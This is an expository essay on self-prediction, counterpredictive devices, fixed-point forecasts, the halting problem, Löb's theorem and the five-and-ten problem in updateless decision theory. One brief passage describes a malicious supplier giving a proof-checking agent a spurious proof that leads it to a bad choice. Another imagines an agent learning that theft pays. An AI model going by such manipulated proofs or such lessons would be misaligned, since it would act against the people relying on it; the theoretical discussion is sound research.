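### The true prediction is that she goes on waiting

Suppose Ann rejects all these ways out and simply waits for her result. Ben, in his dungeon, can predict that she will still be calculating at noon and will lose both jobs. If an agent only waits for a prediction of which option it will take, and nothing interrupts it, the true prediction is that it will keep waiting.

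Something usually does interrupt a real person's deliberation. At ten to twelve Ann may panic and sign whichever letter is on top of the pile. Ben can foresee that too, if he knows enough about her. But then her panic has settled the matter, and her calculation has contributed only by failing to settle it first.

According to *A Turing test for free will* (2013), there is no general technique for telling whether a reasoner will ever reach a decision. But Ann's plan is simple enough for her to work out where it leads. At half past nine, she can conclude that if she sticks to the plan, she will still be waiting at noon. This prediction about herself comes in time to be useful, but it names neither job, so her plan does not tell her what to do about it. However, the prediction only covers what will happen if she sticks to the plan, and she can still decide whether to. Since she wants a job,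 she has a good reason to give the plan up.

Waiting makes sense for some parts of the future. Hieronymi says that when our efforts cannot affect an outcome, we should usually acknowledge that it does not depend on our decisions and plan around it. One of her examples is a person with a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of developing into a terminal illness, whatever she does. Ann treats her choice of job like that illness, but her choice depends on her deciding, even if the past and the laws of nature fix what she will choose.

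### Why none of this needs indeterminism

None of the six steps requires an event without a cause. The argument depends on Ann's analysis affecting her decision, which a determinist can readily accept. Random events in her brain would not help her. She would have to calculate a probability of taking L instead of a definite answer, but her calculation would still affect that probability.

The obstacle is also temporary. Oldenquist points out that the regress does not stop anyone from fully explaining what caused her own past decisions. By one o'clock Ann's deliberation is over, and nothing she thinks now can change it. With enough knowledge, she could trace every cause of what she did, including the calculation and the panic.

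Some writers have nevertheless tried to argue from the failure of self-prediction to the failure of determinism. The argument that Takács takes from Popper applies only to versions of determinism that include predictability from within. The philosopher Carl Ginet argued more directly that decisions cannot have causes, because if they did, a person could in principle know her decision before she made it, which he thought impossible.

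Oldenquist uses the regress to answer this argument. Even if causes fix a person's decision, she herself may not be able to complete a prediction from them, so Ginet's first premise fails. To show that the difficulty has nothing to do with free will, Oldenquist describes a simple machine that reads predictions from punched cards and can do two things, x and y. It is wired to do x when the card predicts y, and y when the card predicts x. Nobody can feed it a true prediction, although its behaviour is entirely mechanical and anyone who keeps the prediction away from it can predict what it will do.

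The waiting argument therefore offers little comfort to people who dislike the thought that others could predict them. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) makes this complaint about self-referential arguments in general, since they cannot stop one person from predicting another. The person predicted could find the prediction in a sealed envelope after acting and be just as shaken as if she had read it beforehand. Oldenquist adds that if Ben merely resolved to keep his prediction secret, instead of being prevented by the dungeon from sharing it, he would also have to predict his own decision not to change his mind and tell Ann.

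## What happens when a prediction is revealed to the one it is about

Ann cannot defy Ben's prediction because it never reaches her. A prediction is revealed when the person or machine it is about receives it before acting. Some people would respond by doing the opposite, and a person or machine that always does so is called a counterpredictive device. Oldenquist's punched-card machine was one. Ismael describes another, a box that flashes red if someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, and green if the prediction is red.

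Suppose an engineer knows the wiring of a box with two coloured lights, the laws of nature and every other relevant fact, and can calculate as fast as she likes. At ten o'clock she must type in which light will flash a minute later. The box is wired to flash the light she doesn't name, so her prediction is bound to be false.

The box could exist in a fully deterministic world. Ismael points out that Newton's laws allow such a tabletop gadget, and that a simple computer program could do the same job. It may even be easy to predict what the box will do. Rummens and Cuypers add a rule that the predictor gives a default answer, say "green", if the calculation yields no solution. Everyone, including the engineer, can then work out at nine that the red light will flash. But if she typed "red", the green light would flash. As Rummens (2022) observes in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*,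 a predictor in this position has a correct prediction that it cannot reveal without making it false.

### MacKay, Scriven and their critics

The case of Peter and the monitor is based on a thought experiment by Donald MacKay, one of the philosophers who started this debate. In his 1960 article *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, MacKay argued that an observer could adjust a prediction of Peter's choice so that it would come true if Peter believed it. He thought Peter would still make no mistake by rejecting it, since its truth would depend on his accepting it. MacKay concluded that until Peter chooses, no single account of the choice is binding on both Peter and the observer. He hoped this would reconcile free will with a mechanical brain.

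Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, went further in one respect, arguing that in some cases an observer cannot infer the choice even if he keeps the prediction to himself. In these cases, the chooser cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about any difference between the options, and he doesn't need to hear the prediction to act against it. In Scriven's example, an insurance agent looks at a driver's record and refuses to cover him for collisions. The driver can tell what the agent expects, and may drive more carefully as a result.

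The chooser in Scriven's main argument gets no such hint, but he knows all the predictor's data and can calculate what follows from them. Suppose that the data imply he will choose L, and that this is true. He can derive the same result, so he knows what the predictor expects and chooses R, which contradicts the supposition. Scriven concludes that the data must either contain a falsehood or imply nothing about the choice. Secrecy would not help the predictor, because he has no prediction to withhold.

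Rummens and Cuypers distinguish what the data imply from what somebody inside the world can deduce from them. In a deterministic world, a complete set of facts and laws implies the choice, whether or not the predictor can derive that choice without disturbing it. Scriven thought he had shown that determinism cannot mean predictability in principle, but he did not think he had refuted determinism. He allowed that we could explain the choice exactly after it was made.

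In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a different fault in Scriven's argument. The predictor must have enough computing power to finish its calculation, or its failure proves nothing. The chooser must also have enough to finish copying that calculation, or he won't know which prediction to defy. Scriven assumed that both could have enough at once, but the amount each needs depends on how much computing the other does.

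Suppose, for simplicity, that the predictor and the chooser can each finish calculating only by doing more steps than the other. If the predictor can do 1,000 steps and the chooser 900, the predictor finishes, the chooser never discovers the prediction, and it comes true. If the chooser can do 1,100, the predictor has to guess. They can't both finish, whatever the numbers. So for every predictor there may be a chooser who escapes it, but it doesn't follow that a single chooser could escape every predictor, as Scriven wanted to prove. Giving the chooser unlimited time would not save Scriven's argument, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither would ever stop calculating.

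This reply does not help the engineer, because she types her prediction in and the box doesn't have to work it out. Revising the prediction doesn't help her either, since the box responds to whatever she finally enters.

P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans (1970) replaced the human chooser with a contrary computer, much as Oldenquist had done with his punched-card machine. Syrakos calls their analysis the clearest anyone has given, and Rummens and Cuypers think the pair's criticism of MacKay succeeded. Landsberg and Evans also treated the problem as an equation, which makes it possible to determine when a revealed prediction can be right.

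### When a revealed prediction comes true

Let P be the prediction, A the act, and f the rule by which the device responds to what it hears, so that A = f(P). The prediction is right if P = A. Together these give:

P = f(P)

A solution is called a fixed point. It is a prediction that comes true when the one predicted reacts to it. A box with two lights can respond in four ways:

| Response | Told "green", it flashes | Told "red", it flashes | Fixed points |
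|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | green | red | green and red |
| Always green | green | green | green |
| Always red | red | red | red |
| Contrary | red | green | none |

Rummens and Cuypers say that equations of this form will generally have no solution. That seems too strong for a single prediction, since three of the four boxes have at least one solution. If a device had n possible acts and we picked its response to each prediction at random, the chance of no solution would be (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 25% for two acts and rises towards about 37% as the number of acts grows.

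Their pessimism makes more sense for a long series of predictions. Alvin Goldman imagined a "book of life" that correctly describes a person's whole life, including what he does after reading it. If the book contained 20 predictions, each with two possible outcomes, and the reader's responses to them were random and independent, the chance that an author could get all of them right would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Real readers don't respond at random, and most would brush their teeth whatever the book predicted.

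Probabilities give the predictor more room. Suppose that the engineer can announce a probability p that the green light will flash, and that the box responds by flashing green with probability g(p). Let its rule be:

g(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p

Suppose a box usually does the opposite of what a forecaster announces. If she announces that green is certain, it flashes green only 10% of the time, and if she announces that green is impossible, it flashes green 90% of the time. Between these extremes, the chance of green falls linearly as her announced probability p rises, so it is 0.9 − 0.8p. Her forecast is right when this chance equals p, which happens at 50%.

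She could also find this number by repeated correction. If she announced 90%, the true probability would be 18%. If she then announced 18%, it would be 75.6%, and each further correction would bring her closer to 50%. Peter's revisions at his monitor were endless, but allowing for the effect of one's own prediction does not always lead to that.

A fixed point exists whenever the response is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. The true probability cannot be below the announced one at p = 0 or above it at p = 1, so without jumps the two must be equal for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to any finite number of options.

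In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, applied this idea to public forecasts. Simon considered elections in which a published poll changes some people's votes, and Grunberg and Modigliani considered economic forecasts to which buyers and sellers react. They showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. If the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast will come true.

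Scriven objected that in real elections the vote may change abruptly when the forecast crosses 50%. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote with no published forecast, but voters worth 5 points will desert him if a forecast says he will win. Any forecast above 50% gives him 47%, and any forecast of 50% or less gives him 52%, so no forecast is right. If the deserters were worth only 1 point, a forecast of 51% would be correct. Scriven added that the pollster succeeds only by knowing what the voters don't, which is how they would vote without a forecast and how they react to one, and that a rich and contrary voter could pay to find out both.

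Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a similar jump in a single person. A machine predicts people with 99% accuracy when they haven't seen its predictions. Bob rebels against the predictions he sees. If the machine announces a probability of 50% or more that he will do something, he doesn't do it, and if it announces a lower probability, he does. His true probability is therefore 0% in the first case and 100% in the second, so no announcement is right. The 1954 results do not apply to Bob because his response jumps from 100% to 0% when the announced probability reaches 50%, skipping the point where a fixed point would otherwise be.

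A real person may not be able to behave like Bob. The forum post *Fixed points and free will* suggests that physics may not allow discontinuous jumps. A transistor's resistance, for instance, varies continuously with the voltage, even though engineers treat it as a switch that is either on or off. A real Bob might waver when the announcement is very close to 50%. Suppose his probability of acting falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the announced figure rises from 49.9% to 50.1%. Then 50% is a fixed point after all, but a fragile one, because if he misreads the figure by a tenth of a percentage point, he becomes certain to act or certain not to.

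Even a perfectly delivered forecast of 50% doesn't help anyone guess what Bob will do this time, but one can still test it. If the machine announced 50% a hundred times and Bob acted every time, the forecast would be wrong. If 50% were a true fixed point, he would act about half the time.

### What makes the prediction fail

Rummens and Cuypers trace the trouble to the fact that a prediction made inside the world is a physical event. Let U₀ again be the initial state of the universe. In a deterministic universe, U₀ fixes both the engineer's prediction P and the box's act A, by some functions r and s. An observer outside the universe makes a prediction P* that is not part of it:

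P = r(U₀), A = s(U₀), P* = A

These are three equations with three unknowns, and the observer can always solve them by working out A. The engineer's position is different:

P = r(U₀), A = s(U₀), P = A

There are now three equations but only two unknowns, P and A. The first two equations determine both, so the third may not hold. We can usually ignore this difficulty, as Clairaut could with his comet, but not with the box.

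Ismael compares the puzzle with time travel. The philosopher John Earman imagined a rocket that fires a probe into the past unless a safety switch is on, and a sensor that turns the switch on if it detects the probe arriving. This is contradictory, because firing the probe would turn on the switch that prevents the firing, while not firing it would leave the switch off and so cause the rocket to fire. A predictor with complete information about the world would create the same kind of loop by giving a box information about the future it is designed to prevent. Ismael answers that no predictor inside the world can have complete information about it.

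That rules out a predictor of everything, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the engineer fails even if we give her all the facts. Ismael's account of interference explains her failure better. Every causal route from the past to the flash passes through her prediction, so knowing more about the past does not help her. Syrakos criticises Ismael for blaming the predictor's ignorance, but that criticism does not apply to the point about interference.

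Victor Gijsbers holds that undecidability lies behind every version of the puzzle. Rummens accepts that it is essential to Gijsbers's example but denies that it is essential to every version. The box supports Rummens, because listing its two inputs and their outputs is enough to show that they never match. Syrakos adds that Turing's undecidability result is about whether a program will ever do something, however long it runs, whereas in this puzzle the predicted event happens at a known time.

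Syrakos blames the rule for how the prediction must be signalled. In his example, a physics student must predict what a timer will show when a pencil hits the floor, and she must signal her answer by holding the pencil for that many seconds before letting go. If she predicts two seconds, she lets go at two seconds, so the pencil would have to reach the floor instantly for her to be right. The examiner has asked for something impossible, which doesn't show that falling pencils are unpredictable. Similarly, if we swapped the labels on the engineer's two keys, the box would make every prediction come true without any change to its wiring.

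This fits well with Rummens and Cuypers's account, which Syrakos calls mostly correct, but the account explains machines better than people. Swapping labels would not defeat a contrary person, who responds to what the prediction means and would defy it in any language she understood. Syrakos accepts this difference and argues from it that people act on reasons and have free will, though he admits that the puzzle alone does not establish that. In a review of Syrakos's paper, Dzhafarov rejects its main point. He imagines an omniscient demon trying to predict whether it will itself move in an hour. The demon knows it can go against any prediction it makes, and Dzhafarov thinks this leaves it unable to make one. He compares this to the Liar paradox.

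People seldom defy every prediction made about them. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that we reject a prediction when we learn certain further facts, for instance that the predictor is using it to manipulate us. They call this "take-it-or-leave-it control" and conjecture that it is part of free agency, even in a deterministic world. They do not equate freedom with unpredictability. A man who helps his neighbour fix a shed because he sees no good reason not to seems no less free because someone predicted it.

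### Three assumptions that cannot all be true

Askell sets out the conflict as three assumptions. Prediction is the assumption that some process always accurately predicts the outcome of any process. Rebellion is the assumption that some process, when it receives a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else. Co-implementation is the assumption that someone successfully runs the two together, giving the first process's prediction to the second. If all three held, the second process would both do and not do what the first predicted.

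Different puzzles lead people to give up different assumptions. In the halting problem, Turing's result counts against Prediction. Faced with the story of a time traveller who tries to kill his own grandfather, most people give up Rebellion and conclude that he cannot succeed. Someone might instead give up Co-implementation and say that the machine will break down whenever researchers try to show Bob its output. Askell finds this unsatisfactory because we usually have no independent reason to expect a breakdown, and because the conflict between the two processes remains even if nobody ever tries to connect them.

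For the two-light box, we should reject Prediction, because anyone can build a contrary box and wire it to a predictor. We also lose little by rejecting it. The machine can still be 99% accurate about people who haven't seen its output, because we have denied only that it can predict everything, including the effects of its own announcements. Askell similarly finds it unsurprising that predictions sometimes fail when they affect the thing being predicted.

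It is more doubtful that Bob can rebel against a prediction when he has to make it himself. Askell notes that Bob might be unable to avoid forming an accurate prediction between intending to act and acting. If so, he could never defy all his own predictions.

### The sealed envelope

A predictor can avoid the conflict by keeping her prediction secret until the person has acted. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, by Scott Aaronson, gives the example of a sealed envelope that the person opens only afterward. Aaronson's predictor, Alice, could instead send a cryptographic commitment, a coded message that fixes her prediction but that the man she is predicting can't read until she sends the key. Either way, he can check that she didn't change her prediction, but he learns it too late to defy it. Since his act no longer depends on her prediction, she doesn't need to find a fixed point,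 meaning a prediction that would stay true after he learned it.

According to Aaronson, Alice needs only slightly more computing power than the man she is predicting. She might still fail if it is physically impossible to gather enough information about his brain without destroying it. Aaronson regards whether this is possible as an open scientific question, which no paradox about revealed predictions can settle.

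The person being predicted could try to behave at random, which Scriven points out would reduce a predictor's success to one in n for n options. But people are bad at being random without dice. Aaronson once wrote a program that guessed whether a user would next press G or H, using only crude patterns in the earlier presses, and it was right about 70% of the time.

Keeping a prediction secret is also harder than it sounds. Rummens warns that someone who secretly acts on a prediction may give it away, as Scriven's insurance agent did. A predictor is safest when the forecast changes nothing the chooser notices. *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences* (Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, 2023) gives the everyday example of Janet, who expects her friend Pippa to turn down a job in Hong Kong and keeps the thought to herself.

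### Why Ann's problem is different

The engineer's prediction fails because the box responds by making it false. The waiting argument doesn't depend on such a response, because Ann's problem is that she never reaches a prediction. If she did reach one, it would come true, since she is like the obedient box in the table, which has two fixed points.

Gaifman compares a prediction revealed to the contrary box to the Liar, and Ann's prediction to the Truth Teller. If Ann planned to defy her calculation instead of obeying it, she would also have the engineer's problem, but she would get stuck before that problem mattered, like the computer in Syrakos's domino room.

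Revealing a prediction therefore makes it false in one case and true in the other. If Ben escaped from his dungeon and told a contrary person what he expected her to do, he would make his prediction false. If he telephoned Ann at ten o'clock and said "L", she would stop waiting and he would be right, but he would also be right if he said "R". He could not work out from what he knew of Ann's plan which letter to announce, so he would have to choose one himself.

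## What a program can work out about its own output

If we replace Ann with a computer program, we can prove things about self-prediction. The program's decision is its output, and its deliberation is the run that produces it. Its source code, the text of its instructions, takes the place of her character and brain. In the examples below, the code and the input determine the output, except where a programmer adds randomness.

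### How a program can have its own source code

To predict itself, a program needs a description of itself. Popper's man could never finish the plan of the room he was drawing in, but a program can have a complete copy of its own source code. This follows from the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. Let f be any mechanical procedure that takes the text of a program and an input x. Then there is a program e that treats every input just as f would if f also had e's text:

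e(x) = f(e, x)

So whatever a programmer can do with the code of other programs, she can write a program that does it with its own code.

The program does not have to contain a full copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. It contains part of its text and a recipe for building the whole. An English instruction can work the same way:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

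Anyone who obeys this instruction writes out all of it. Popper's predictor had a harder task because it needed a description of its memory, which changes at every step, whereas source code stays the same while the program runs.

### A program that simulates itself in order to choose

Ann's plan takes four lines:

```
def choose():
    letter = simulate(source code of choose)
    if letter == "L": return "L"
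    return "R"
```

The first line names the program. The second simulates that same program step by step and waits for it to return a letter. The last two lines follow the result.

The program never returns a letter. Suppose it did, after n steps. The simulation would have to reproduce all n steps, which takes at least n steps, and the program would need at least one more to return the letter. So n would be at least n + 1, which is impossible. The same proof works if we change the last two lines so that the program returns a different letter from the one the simulation gives.

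Two programs that simulate each other can get stuck in the same way. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates on programs that search for proofs about each other instead.

The proof that `choose` never halts depends on counting the steps of a simulation, so a programmer might hope to replace `simulate` with a routine that works out any program's output from its code without simulating it.

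### The halting problem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no routine can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, presents the proof as a contest between a predictor and an agent. If a universal predictor existed, someone could write an agent that runs the predictor on the agent's own code and does the opposite of what is predicted. The agent would run forever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop if the prediction was that it would run forever. The prediction would be wrong in both cases, so a universal predictor cannot exist.

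Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, adapt the proof to choices between 0 and 1. Suppose that a program A(p, i) correctly predicts what any agent p will choose on input i. Define an agent R that takes the code of a program p as its input and reverses A's prediction about what p does with its own code:

R(p) = 1 if A(p, p) = 0, and R(p) = 0 if A(p, p) = 1

When R is given its own code, it chooses 1 if A predicts 0, and 0 if A predicts 1. Nayakar and Srikanth conclude that A can avoid the contradiction only by running forever. But then R waits forever for A's answer and never chooses. The true prediction is that R will make no choice, but A never gives it. Lewis and Richardson foresaw this stalemate when they considered a predictor and a contrary chooser who both had unlimited time.

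R is like the contrary box, except that R has the predictor's code and computes the prediction itself, so nobody has to reveal it.

The physicist Seth Lloyd applies Turing's result to anything that makes decisions by a process a computer could simulate. In *A Turing test for free will* he concludes that there is no general technique for working out what such a "decider" will decide. Any method must fail on some fraction of cases, although better methods can make that fraction smaller.

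### Predicting a decision before a deadline

Turing's proof assumes unlimited time, but Ann has to answer by noon. A deadline makes every decision predictable in one sense, because anyone with the code can run it until the deadline and see what happens. The remaining question is whether anyone can get the answer sooner.

Lloyd answers it with the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, it states that computers can solve some problems in a longer time that they cannot solve in a shorter one. Lloyd considers deciders that answer yes or no within T steps, where T depends on the length of the question and of the decider's code, and he counts silence at the deadline as a no. We can number the deciders and the questions and put the answers in a table, which begins, say, like this:

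| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | yes | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | no | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose some general method could fill in any cell of the table within T steps. We could then build a new decider, g, that uses the method to look up the diagonal cells and reverses them, answering no to question 1, yes to question 2 and no to question 3. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so g would also answer within T steps and would have its own row in the table. But g differs from decider 1 on question 1, from decider 2 on question 2, and so on. If g were decider 500, it would have to differ from itself on question 500, which is impossible. So no general method can fill in every cell within T steps.

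Lloyd infers that self-prediction does not save a decider any work. As he puts it, "It is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." He thinks people feel free, even if their decisions follow from mechanical laws, because they generally have to think a decision through to find out what it will be.

### Particular programs can have short cuts

These theorems concern methods that have to work for a whole class of programs. Every such method fails to predict some decision quickly, but a different method might predict that decision easily. Lloyd recognises this when he says that some deciders can always be predicted and every decider can be predicted some of the time, although no single method can predict every decision.

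Elsewhere Lloyd claims more than the proof shows. He writes that a decider cannot know her decision beforehand without effectively simulating the whole process. But if a program adds up the first million whole numbers, ignores the total and returns L, a reader can see at once what it will return. By the recursion theorem, the programmer could even have the program inspect its own last line and print "I am going to return L" before it starts adding. Lloyd also writes that predicting our decisions takes on average at least as much computation as making them, but the table argument shows only that some predictions are slow.

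Lloyd himself was once easy to predict. He and his wife used to have lunch at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible. But he always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife always knew he would.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson illustrates how little extra computing power his predictor Alice needs by noting that some program can simulate any n²-step program in about n^2.0001 steps. If n is 1,000, the original takes a million steps and the simulation fewer than 700 more, ignoring the constant factors that would matter on a real machine. The time hierarchy theorem rules out only a simulation that takes significantly fewer than n² steps. Because the theorem limits the number of steps and not how long each one takes, Ben could run the simulation on a faster computer and finish well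 before the person he is predicting. Ann can't do this because her simulation has to run on the same brain as the decision.

How quickly a prediction can be computed may not matter to the question of free will. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, imagine John, a cook whose memories of his late Canadian wife sometimes lead him to make an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Researchers scan his flat at night, lock the data and a computer in a safe, and simulate his choice of breakfast. If the simulation finishes at dawn, they can say they knew his choice before he did, and if it finishes after breakfast, they can still show him that it followed from the previous night's data. Krumm and Müller argue that any threat to his freedom is the same in both cases.

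They think it matters more whether the simulation had to reproduce his thoughts about his wife. If every successful simulation had to reproduce them, those thoughts would still be the source of the choice. They conjecture that most computations have this property, but they have not been able to prove it. But speed matters for Ann, because a prediction that arrives after noon cannot help her choose.

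The waiting argument does not need any of these theorems, because it concerns one particular plan. But the theorems rule out a universal short cut that could replace Ann's simulation, so she would have to find one that works for her in particular.

### An agent that looks for proofs

A proof is one kind of short cut. We can prove that the adding program returns L without doing any of the additions, and a program can likewise search for proofs about its own output. If it checks only proofs up to a certain length, the search must end, so the program can't get stuck as `choose` does. The fourth step of the waiting argument relies on the analysis following causes in the order they occur, which a proof doesn't have to do.

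But a program that can prove things about itself faces a new difficulty, which decision theorists call the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it should obviously take the $10. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that reasons correctly and still takes the $5.

The agent has its own code and that of its world, which simply pays whatever the agent takes. It spends a long but limited time searching for a proof of some statement of this form:

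If I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y.

If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

In the agent's logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So if the agent does not take the $10, every statement beginning "if I take $10" is true, however absurd its ending. Let P be the statement "If I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". The argument then runs as follows:

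1. Suppose that P has a proof, and that the search is long enough to find it.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.
6. The agent's proof system can derive line 5, because it has the code of both the agent and the world.
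7. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof.
8. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and the proof is correct because the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking longer does not help, because the proof contains no error for the agent to find.

The forum post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. It describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks it, and does whatever the proof shows to be best. A malicious supplier can give the agent a spurious proof that passes the check and leads it to make a bad choice.

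### Where Löb's theorem comes in

Line 7 may look like a trick, since lines 1 to 5 only show what would follow *if* P had a proof. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that in this situation there really is one. His theorem covers any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If the system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. With □P for "P is provable", Löb's theorem is:

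□(□P → P) → □P

Löb's theorem implies that a system can prove □P → P (if P is provable in the system, then P is true) only when it can also prove P itself. So even a trustworthy system cannot prove, for every P, that its own proofs are reliable.

The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself, by a method similar to the one that lets a program have its own code. S is the sentence "If S is provable, then P". Assume that the system can prove □P → P. It can then reason as follows:

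1. Suppose S is provable. Then it is also provable that S is provable.
2. S and "S is provable" together give P, so P is provable.
3. By the assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So P is true.
4. Lines 1 to 3 show that if S is provable, then P. But that is S itself, so the system has now proved S.
5. Since the system has proved S, it can also prove that S is provable. From these two it derives P.

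The reasoning needs only three facts about provability. If the system proves a statement, it can also prove that the statement is provable. The system can itself prove that this first fact holds in general. Finally, if "A" and "if A, then B" are both provable, so is B. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that many standard logics give knowledge and belief the same three properties. If we add self-referring sentences to these logics, Löb's theorem applies to what an agent believes as well as to what it can prove. An agent that believed "if I believe this, it is true" of every statement would then believe every statement, so these logics become inconsistent.

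The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* concludes that if an agent of this kind believes that believing P would make P true, it must eventually believe P. Real people do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so the theorem does not force Ann to believe she will take L. If it did, the same reasoning would also make her believe she will take R.

Löb's theorem shows what happens when a program follows Ann's plan. Suppose a program searches for a proof that it will return L, returns L if it finds one, and otherwise returns R. If the search is long enough, the program finds a proof and returns L. This is because the program can show from its code that a proof that it returns L would make it return L, and by Löb's theorem it follows that such a proof exists. The result is surprising because the program returns L only if it has already found a proof that it will, so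 it seems that the search must fail.

Duclaux and colleagues discuss a program of this kind called DupocBot, which plays a game where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the limit is large enough. They used a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so the copies don't need an endless chain of proofs about proofs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) had already used Löb's theorem to obtain cooperation between programs that are not exact copies.

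If Ann were a program that searched for proofs, her plan could therefore produce a letter, but she would learn nothing about the jobs from it. The programmer chooses the letter by deciding which one the program tries to prove it will return. If we swap L and R in the code, so that the program looks for a proof that it will return R, it returns R.

### Why the order of the search matters

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly in their example, because their agent takes the $5 when it finds a suitable proof and the $10 by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what each action yields and then take the better action. If it checked short proofs first, it would take the $10, since it is easy to prove from the world's code that each bill is worth its face value. But in a more complicated world these proofs get longer while the spurious ones hardly grow, so the agent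 may find a spurious proof first.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out exactly when this happens in a simplified model. The agent considers each act in turn. It asks whether the act provably brings $0, $5 or $10, checking these payoffs in an order fixed for that act, and stops at the first yes. An oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any statement has a proof, answers the questions. If the agent asks about $5 first for the $5 bill and about $0 first for the $10 bill, it will take the $5.

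The agent goes wrong because it can prove facts about its own search. To derive its choice, it has to get from "a proof exists that the $10 brings nothing" to "I will find that proof before any other about the $10". It cannot take that step without information about the order of the search.

### Choosing at random now and then

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can prove that it will not take the $10. A similar difficulty arises for agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. If an agent is certain it will not take the $10, the probability of its doing so is 0, and its chance of getting $10 given that it takes the $10 bill is:

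P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(gets $10 and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0

This has no value, so the agent cannot compare the two acts.

Giving the agent a little uncertainty about what it will do, on the grounds that its hardware could always fail, is not enough. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that almost always takes the worse act and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. The best act now has a probability above zero, but when the agent considers what to expect if it takes that act, it has to assume that it has been damaged, and it would even pay to have itself reset. So it may judge the worse act better and keep taking it. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent that is only 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still fall for the spurious proof within that 95%.

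A more promising repair is to make the agent occasionally choose an act at random. Researchers call this epsilon-exploration, after the Greek letter they use for the small probability of a random choice. If the agent faces the same choice often enough, it will sometimes take the $10 and learn that doing so brings $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to prevent such predictions is to make the agent switch acts whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

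An agent that sometimes chooses at random will sometimes choose badly. If it tosses a coin on 1% of its choices between $5 and $10, it loses 2.5 cents per choice on average. That loss might be acceptable, but the agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from its random choices. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants someone who would not steal. An unpredictable, one-off theft might go unpunished, so the agent could learn from exploration that stealing is profitable. If it then adopted stealing as its normal policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and refuse to hire it.

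### Doing whatever one proves one will not do

The second repair uses no randomness. Vladimir Slepnev published it in 2011 in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, crediting the basic idea to Nesov and himself. UDT is updateless decision theory, a theory of how to choose when others may be able to predict one's choices. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether its proof system can prove that the agent will not take some act. If so, the agent immediately takes that act. People call this "playing chicken with the universe".

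The rule works in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the system could prove that taking the $10 brings nothing. It can also prove, from the world's code alone, that taking the $10 brings $10. The agent can't get both nothing and $10, so the system could prove that the agent will not take the $10. The rule would then make the agent take it, and the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only true statements, it never proves that the $10 brings nothing. The remaining proofs give the correct payoffs, and the agent takes the $10.

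The rule turns the agent into a counterpredictive device for its own proofs. Since a sound system cannot prove a falsehood, it never proves a prediction that the agent would defy. Although the rule is therefore never triggered, it guarantees a version of the openness that Kapitan thought deliberation requires, because neither taking the $10 nor leaving it follows from the agent's axioms. As Nesov points out, the agent can still prove what would follow from each act, which is all it needs to compare them.

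Slepnev's agent needs an oracle, and Turing's result means that no computer program could act as one. Nesov describes a version for ordinary programs. Suppose the honest proofs are at most 1,000 lines long. If a spurious proof of the same length existed, combining it with an honest one would give a proof, slightly over 2,000 lines long, that the agent will not take the act in question. So the agent only needs to check all proofs up to that length and defy any prediction it finds. A longer proof of what it will do may exist, but the agent will have decided before reaching it. However, the programmer has to know the length of the honest proofs in advance, and a reader objected that this length could depend on how far the agent checks. Nesov accepted that it might.

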